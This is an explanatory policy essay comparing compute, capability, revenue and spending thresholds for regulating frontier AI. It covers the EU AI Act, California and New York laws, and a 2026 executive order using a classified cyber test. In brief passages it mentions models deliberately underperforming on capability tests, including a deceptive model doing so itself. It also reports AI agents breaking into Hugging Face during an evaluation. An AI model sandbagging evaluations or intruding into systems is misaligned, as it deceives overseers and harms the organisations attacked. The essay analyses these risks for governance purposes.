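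The study does not support 10^26 operations as the threshold. Even the largest Llama 3.1 model was trained with well under that amount of compute. The researchers acknowledge that two model families are too few to establish a general pattern, and that their measure may be too high if a model knows less about dangerous subjects than about harmless ones. A better study would test models from many developers, with known training compute, on realistic biological and cyber tasks, and compare old and new models trained with the same compute. It would also need information that those developers prefer to keep secret.

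Training compute seems to be a poor proxy for less catastrophic harms. *Small models, big threats* simulated several campaigns of social harm to estimate how much compute a malicious person would need, and found that many were easy to run on consumer hardware. A threshold on training compute is useless against these. But the order's definition was aimed at more serious dangers, so this finding is a better reason to add other rules than to abandon the threshold.

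### Harm that depends on use

Tech Policy Press' *Bigger might not be better* describes a government system for detecting benefits fraud that needed very little computing power. The system used people's nationality and income to decide whom to investigate. It discriminated against minorities and poorer families, and the wrongful accusations led to unjust debts, broken families and suicides. The article concludes that risk comes from how people design and use a system, and that compute thresholds encourage the mistaken belief that risk comes from the model alone.

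Heim and Koessler agree about cases like this one, so they would leave discrimination to rules on how organisations use AI. The example shows that AI policy needs more than compute thresholds, and few defenders of thresholds claim otherwise. It is less relevant to a model that could help someone design a weapon. How people use such a model also matters, but if the developer has published the weights, the government may have no later chance to control that use.

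The day after Biden signed the order, Narayanan and colleagues expressed doubt that a compute threshold, or any other criterion fixed in advance, could predict how risky an individual model would be. But they thought the reports the order required, taken together, could help the government understand the risks better. Similarly, a tax office can learn where money is moving from reports of large cash payments, even though most of the payments are innocent.

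This seems the right standard for the order. It also explains why critics and defenders of compute often seem to be answering different questions. Hooker shows that compute is a poor measure of one model's danger, while Heim and Koessler want to use it to choose which models to examine.

### Would testing abilities be better?

The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) asked BIS to replace its compute threshold with one based on performance. The Center, part of a Washington technology policy think tank, argued that some models trained with a great deal of compute might pose little threat, while smaller, more capable ones might pose more. It wanted thresholds to change as models' abilities did. It also noted that the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which, like BIS, is part of the Commerce Department, already advised developers to judge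 risk by testing abilities.

The institute, however, was telling developers how to assess models, while BIS had to decide which developers to contact. A performance threshold could not have triggered reports on planned runs, because there would have been no model to test. BIS would also have had to choose the tests, and companies would have had to run them on many models just to find out whether they needed to report.

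Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, separate three kinds of threshold according to what each one measures:

- A compute threshold measures the operations used in training. They too would use it only as a first filter.
- A capability threshold measures what a model can do, such as whether it can guide a novice through making a pathogen. They would use it as a main trigger for extra safety measures.
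- A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, US aviation rules say that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

A risk threshold comes closest to what people care about, but AI has no equivalent of aviation's long record of flights and accidents. Koessler and colleagues therefore want companies and regulators to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

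Capability tests also have weaknesses. Heim and Koessler note that small changes in a question's wording can change a model's score, and that proving a model lacks an ability is very hard. A company might also make its model underperform on purpose, or a deceptive model might do so itself. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that tests for known dangers cannot detect unknown ones, and proposes using broad tests of ability to decide when to adjust the compute threshold.

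Hooker proposes that a regulator rank each year's models on an index that includes compute and tests chosen for the risks of most concern, then examine the top 5 to 10 percent. She compares this cutoff to the European Union's poverty line, which is set at 60 percent of median income and moves as wages do. The regulator would always have current models to study and would build expertise by studying them.

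But a ranking doesn't measure danger any better than a fixed number does. It would select the top models even in a year when all of them were harmless, and would miss some dangerous models in a year when there were many. The number selected would also depend on how many trivial models other people released. A developer could not know before training where its model would rank, so Hooker's index would work better for choosing which finished models to test than for collecting advance notice.

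### When the threshold misses a dangerous model

How much these faults matter depends on what the rule requires. If the threshold misses a dangerous model, the government does not learn that the model is coming, how well the developer protects the weights or what the red team found. The order gave officials no power to stop such a model, so missing one matters only to the extent that they would have used this information.

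If a small model catches up with an ability that larger ones already had, officials would already have learned of that ability from earlier reports. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations. Developers could reproduce it with 10^25 operations after about 25 months if efficiency improves threefold a year, or about 15 months if it improves sixfold. Officials could use that time to improve the screening of DNA orders or help companies repair their software. On this view, algorithmic progress is a reason to collect reports on the largest models, because models trained with much less compute will have the same abilities a year or two later.

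The threshold fails completely if the danger first appears in a small model. Specialised tools are the most likely case, since a program that designs molecules or biological sequences may never need much compute. A small general-purpose model could also be dangerous if its developer found a much better way to train it. The government would need to learn about these models from other sources, such as voluntary disclosure, intelligence or its own testing.

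Developers might also stay below the threshold on purpose. Narayanan and colleagues feared a two-tier market in which some companies trained models just under it to avoid reporting. Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that thresholds give developers one more reason to find methods that use less compute. But Narayanan and colleagues also noted that cost already gives companies a far stronger reason to do so. A developer that cuts a tenth from the cost of a $70 million training run saves $7 million, far more than it would save by avoiding reporting.

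### When it includes a harmless one

If the 10^26-operation threshold covers a harmless model, complying costs the company little compared with training the model. Even at $200 an hour, the 330 hours of work a year implied by BIS's estimate would cost $66,000, less than a thousandth of the cost of the chips for one training run. The company also has to trust BIS to keep details of its security confidential.

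Some harmless developers would be more likely than others to cross the threshold. Hooker notes that a model serving many languages needs more compute to match the performance of a single-language model of the same size, so a single threshold may penalise developers who try to reach more of the world. The Center for Data Innovation worried about open-source projects, which have many contributors and where it may be unclear who owns the model. This is a fair objection to BIS's planned questions about ownership, but it is less convincing as an objection to the threshold, since somebody has to pay for 70 million chip-hours and BIS could ask them.

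Reporting becomes a greater burden if a regulator lowers the threshold to keep up with algorithmic progress. At 4.6 × 10^23 operations, the sixfold figure for October 2026, the chips for a run might cost $120,000 to $320,000. If reporting still took 330 hours, it would add between a fifth and a half to that cost. A lower threshold would also cover many more models. Kumar and Manning forecast 45 to 148 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above 10^25. The regulator would have to read all of those reports, and most would probably concern harmless models.

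A regulator therefore cannot adjust a single threshold so that it keeps covering both the same level of ability and the same small group of companies. LawAI, where Charlie Bullock works, warned in comments on a California report that an outdated threshold can cover large models that have proved safe while missing smaller ones that deserve attention. For a reporting requirement, it is probably better to leave the threshold high, accept that it will miss some models, and look for those in other ways.

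That conclusion does not apply to a rule that requires costly safety measures or restricts a model's release. Under such a rule, a harmless model included by mistake could cost its developer millions of dollars or never reach the public, and a dangerous model left out would avoid the safeguards as well as the reporting. A threshold that was good enough for collecting reports could easily be reused in these stricter laws. Hooker quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian as saying that the order's initial values had huge "signaling power", and she thought they had probably influenced the EU's AI Act.

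## What triggers other than 10^26 have lawmakers and agencies used?

Lawmakers reused the 10^26 figure in rules with heavier duties, usually alongside a second test of cost or company revenue. The European Union and the US Treasury set lower thresholds, and a federal order of June 2026 has no compute threshold. These rules differ in how early developers can know they will be covered, which developers they cover, who can change the threshold, and what happens when the threshold misclassifies a model.

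| Rule | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10^25 operations, or a decision by the European Commission | Safety and security duties |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | More than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million | Safety duties |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | More than 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Transparency and published safety plans |
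| New York's RAISE Act in its final form (effective January 2027) | Compute and company revenue | Safety and reporting duties |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Company revenue | Audits |
| Treasury rule on outbound investment (in force since January 2025) | More than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 for biology; notice above 10^23 | Ban on certain US investments in China, or a duty to report them |
| Export rule on model weights (January 2025, since rescinded) | More than 10^26 operations and unpublished weights | Export licence |
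| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | A classified test of cyber ability | Request for early government access |

### The EU's presumption

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The Act classes models with these capabilities as having "systemic risk", and their developers must also test them, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

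The 2023 order left it unclear whether its 10^26-operation threshold replaced the definition of a dual-use foundation model or narrowed it. The EU avoided that problem by making the model's capability the legal test and treating the number of operations as evidence of that capability. Crossing 10^25 operations shifts the burden of proof to the developer.

A developer can usually tell in advance whether its model will cross the compute threshold. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives it two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". The Act's explanatory text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, says this advance knowledge is especially relevant to the compute threshold, because companies plan large training runs and reserve the chips well ahead. The notice may still come only a few weeks before the main run.

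Since 10^25 is a tenth of the US general threshold, the presumption covers many more models. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B are both above 10^25. The Commission also uses a much lower number to decide which models count as general-purpose. Its FAQ gives an indicative figure of 10^23 operations for models that generate language, or turn text into images or video. Providers of these models have lighter duties, such as documentation. The figure matches the 2023 order's biological threshold, but the Commission uses it to separate general-purpose models from narrow ones, which is unrelated to weapons.

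Unlike the 2023 order, Article 52 of the EU AI Act lets a company argue, when it gives notice, that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. A company might do this if it used 3 × 10^25 operations but trained the model so badly that it performs no better than far smaller ones. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the argument has to rest on the model's capabilities. The company must substantiate the argument, and if it fails to persuade the Commission, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

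The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those the threshold is meant to capture, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111*. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria it must consider, including the number of parameters, the data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and the number of users. The Act presumes a large impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. In guidance on AI agents, the European Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

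DeepSeek-V3 used about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of the 10^25 that triggers the presumption, but the Commission could still designate it, or a model built on it, without changing the law. The developer could ask for a reassessment after six months if it had new reasons. Because of this power, a company whose model used fewer than 10^25 operations can never be quite sure that it will stay outside the class.

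Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, with better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The Commission can do so through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The threshold was still 10^25 in the text of 27 July 2026, which incorporates that year's amendments to the Act.

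Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It must also publish a list of the models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

### Compute plus the cost of training

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and those operations cost more than $100 million. Developers would have calculated the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training, so they could have applied both tests before they began.

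The price of chips determined which test was harder to meet. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a developer would have passed the compute test first and needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to reach the $100 million cost test. If 10^26 operations had cost $140 million, the developer would have passed the cost test first, at about 7 × 10^25 operations.

As chips improve, the cost test increasingly determines which models are covered. If computing power per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, $100 million buys four times as many operations after about four years, so on the lower estimate the effective threshold would rise to nearly 6 × 10^26. This keeps small companies out of the rule, as the bill's supporters wanted. But algorithms also improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 2.5 to 3 a year, and a dollar buys about 1.4 times as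 much compute each year, then $100 million buys the equivalent of roughly three and a half to four times as much compute each year. A $99 million model would therefore be more capable each year but still exempt. The bill let a state agency revise the compute figure from 2027, but the dollar figure could change only with inflation.

California's SB 1047 used another fixed threshold for modified models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have produced a new covered model, while a smaller modification would have produced a "derivative" of the old one. The EU's test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For an original trained with 10^26 operations, the two thresholds are almost the same. For one the size of Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, the EU's threshold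 is about 1.7 × 10^26, more than five times California's. The EU's fraction seems the better guide to whether the result is really a different model, because it measures the added compute relative to the original training.

Newsom objected to the bill's choice of models. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, his veto statement said that smaller, specialised models could pose similar or greater risks. That criticism is fair, but it would have applied equally to a threshold without the cost test, and the law he signed a year later used 10^26 again.

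### Compute plus company revenue

That law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained on broad data with more than 10^26 operations, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The conditions on broad data and adaptability closely resemble parts of the 2023 definition. California dropped the minimum number of parameters and, more importantly, the requirement that the model be good at something dangerous. The law therefore covers a general-purpose chatbot trained above the threshold even if it is harmless. It would not cover a weather model, however large, because such a model isn't designed for general output. The operation count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by moving computation from pre-training to post-training.

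Every developer of a frontier model must publish information about the model and report serious safety incidents. A developer with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year must also publish a company-wide plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise its risk assessments. Revenue from affiliated companies counts, so a large company cannot avoid these extra duties by moving its AI work into a subsidiary that sells nothing.

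A company knows last year's revenue before it trains anything, so this test is even more predictable than the cost test. The test's weakness is that investors can pay for training long before customers do. A start-up that had raised several billion dollars but had no product could train a model at ten times the threshold and still owe only the lighter duties, even though its lack of sales would not make the model safer.

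SB 53 has no procedure like the EU's for adding or removing a single model. The California Department of Technology must assess the definition by 1 January 2027 and recommend any changes, but only the legislature can make them. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn quote a passage in the law acknowledging that smaller developers' models may pose catastrophic risks, in which case "additional legislation may be needed". Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" and accepted that some powerful models might not be covered.

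New York arrived at much the same design. Its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and models distilled from them. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe this version and mention an Arizona bill, HB 4098, with the same tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The final form replaces the cost test with a company revenue test, using California's $500 million figure.

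Illinois's SB 315 uses revenue to decide which developers must undergo audits. A revenue test makes more sense for audits than for reporting, because an outside audit is expensive and a small company may not be able to afford one. But the test would also exempt a well-funded start-up that has no sales and could afford an audit.

Other states based their triggers on how people use AI instead of how developers train it. Colorado's 2024 law applies to systems that make, or substantially influence, a "consequential decision" in areas such as employment, lending, housing or health care. The law covers even a simple program that rejects loan applicants, which no compute threshold would. It does little about a model that could help someone attack a power grid, because an attacker is unlikely to comply with a law on responsible use.

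### Investment and export rules

The Treasury's outbound investment rule restricts what Americans may finance in China. It forbids certain transactions involving AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the training data is primarily biological sequences. Americans must also notify the Treasury of certain investments in systems trained with more than 10^23 operations.

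The Treasury's general threshold for a ban is ten times lower than the 2023 order's threshold, and its biological threshold is ten times higher, so the general threshold is now ten times the biological one instead of a thousand times. The biological threshold is also now above what university laboratories might reach. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 falls between 10^23 and 10^25 operations, so an investment in a similar project could require notice without being banned. The Chinese protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B, at roughly 6 × 10^23 operations, would fall below the Treasury's threshold for a ban and above its threshold for notice.

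The investor has to comply rather than the developer, and may know little about the training run. An American fund considering a Chinese start-up has to ask how much compute the company has used or plans to use, and judge whether the answer is believable, since a company that wants the money has a reason to give a low figure.

The export rule of January 2025, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, made the most restrictive use of 10^26. BIS issued it in the last days of the Biden administration, mainly to control where advanced AI chips could go. It also required a licence to export a model's weights to most countries if the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. Weights that the developer had published were exempt, since a licence cannot stop people from downloading them.

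Exporting even a harmless model above the threshold would therefore have required the government's permission, whereas the 2023 order had required only a report. BIS had adopted the threshold without any new public evidence that models become dangerous at that level. Companies never had to comply with the licensing requirement, because BIS announced in May 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it was rescinding the rule. As of summer 2026, the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) still expected a replacement.

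### A classified test of cyber ability

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, uses a model's ability in cyber operations as the trigger. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not define its central term, "covered frontier model". It told three departments to create a classified way of testing AI models' cyber abilities and to set the threshold at which a model counts as one: the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA, its cyber-defence agency).

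The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The Commerce Department, which ran the reporting system under the 2023 order, has only a consulting role.

Trump's order arose from concern about models like Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* describes how Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, faster than anyone could repair them. Anthropic held the model back and gave a preview to about 150 organisations involved in cyber defence. The order creates a similar standing arrangement. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, give officials access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, and help to choose those partners. Trump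 rejected an earlier draft with a 90-day period hours before he was due to sign it.

Developers can decline to give access, and the order explicitly rules out any licensing or preclearance requirement, but the NSA can apply the label without their consent. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Breaking Defense, complained that the NSA applies it "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". A developer that refuses to cooperate may still avoid the label for a while, because the NSA can hardly test an unreleased model without access to it. Wilson Sonsini notes that the order does not say how the government would obtain such a model.

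Companies have other reasons to cooperate. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) warns that a company that stays out could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming a trusted partner. Wilson Sonsini points out that the president could still demand information under the Defense Production Act, as Biden did, and considers a covered frontier model a strong candidate for export controls. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, and a developer deciding whether to volunteer would know that.

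Some critics fear favouritism. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said that involving the government in early access could invite "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The article lends his concern some support by reporting that the Defense Department had recently labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that Anthropic was suing to overturn the designation.

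### What has happened since August 2026

The agencies' deadline was 1 August. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026), an official said that month that the framework was final. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or when companies would start using it. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reported that officials had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic and had no plan to publish the details. It also cited a Politico report that the testing would cover only the top products of American developers. If so, the testing would not cover a highly capable open model from China, even though attackers could download it.

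By September a coalition of groups from the left and the right was asking the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The White House had not released the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) noted that "covered frontier model" still had no public definition. No public list exists of models that have received the label, so outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA has used it.

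### Relevance against predictability

A test of cyber ability can identify dangerous models that fall below compute thresholds. The NSA could designate an eight-billion-parameter language model that was very good at breaking into computers, and choose not to designate one trained with 10^27 operations that was no use to hackers.

The gain applies to only one of the dangers in the 2023 definition, cyberattacks. Under the new order, a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen is not a covered frontier model unless it is also good at cyberattacks.

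A trigger based on test results makes planning harder, because a developer cannot know before training whether the order will cover its model. It can test the model during training, but it does not know which tests the government uses or what score would bring the model under the order. Levi and colleagues advise developers to assess their models' cyber abilities themselves, arrange security clearances for staff and allow up to 30 days in their release schedules. Even that may not be enough, since Wilson Sonsini found no deadline for the government to decide whether a model qualifies.

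Developers also have little chance of correcting a mistake, because the order requires the assessment to be shared with them only "as appropriate", and a company that has not seen the evidence can hardly dispute it. The Federation of American Scientists also points out that the NSA both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check for errors. It proposes that research centres that already do classified work for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. These centres do not depend on AI companies for money, and federal agencies would keep the final decision. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. Adding another assessor would take time, but a second opinion seems worth the delay.

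There are arguments for keeping the test secret. A published set of hacking problems would help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass it or deliberately fail it. Semafor's columnist adds that the science of testing is still immature, so the process mainly helps by giving the government a head start on new cyber abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. Secrecy also lets agencies revise the test quickly as models improve.

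But these reasons justify hiding only the test questions. A professional licensing board can publish its syllabus and pass mark without publishing next year's exam. The government could similarly describe the kinds of cyber task it tests, how well a model must do, how long a decision takes and how a developer can appeal. An exact pass mark might help a company that wanted to stay just below it, so officials might reasonably keep that vague. Attackers seem less likely to learn anything useful from a deadline or an appeals procedure.

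A more basic gap in Executive Order 14409 is that the NSA can assess only the models it knows about and can obtain. The order provides for testing but relies on developers to volunteer their models. With a compute threshold as a first filter, the NSA could at least learn which large models were coming. The 2023 order had such a filter but never properly developed the testing that should follow.

### Regulating companies instead of models

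Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that lawmakers regulate the largest developers as companies instead of classifying models. One possible trigger is annual spending on AI research and development, for example $1 billion. In their view, much of the danger depends on how a company guards its weights, tests its systems and uses new models internally before anyone outside has seen them. Rules for each model work poorly when a developer constantly retrains and combines models.

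A test based on research spending uses a figure that a company knows before it starts a training run. It also covers start-ups with plenty of investors but no customers, which SB 53's revenue test does not. Regulators would avoid most disputes over how to count compute for synthetic data, discarded runs and distillation. However, there would be new accounting disputes, for example over whether a self-driving car programme counts as AI research. A company might also divide its work among affiliates to stay below the threshold unless the law added their spending together.

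The main objection to a spending test is that a company below the line can still build a dangerous model. If the chips for a run of 10^26 operations cost $70 million, the run would use only 7 percent of a $1 billion budget, so a company could cross the 2023 order's threshold several times a year and stay well below the spending line. A small laboratory could also build a dangerous model by using a better algorithm or distilling a larger company's model. Supporters can answer that the biggest spenders will usually reach new abilities first, but supporters of compute thresholds make the same defence, and it has the same exceptions. A regulator could add a capability test to cover these cases, but it would then have to classify models again, not just companies.

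Events in 2026 gave the company-based approach some support. In July, a large number of AI agents broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation, before any release that could have triggered the 30-day review. On 29 September, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as committing them to safety policies, risk reviews and audits. The controls apply during both training and deployment, and cover biological and chemical threats as well as hacking. Because the accord applies to the companies that signed it, it doesn't need a threshold.

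In December, the White House announced dates for carrying out the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that January date.

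Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement and does not appear to apply to companies other than its signatories, which were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Any other company could train a model of any size or ability without having obligations under the accord.
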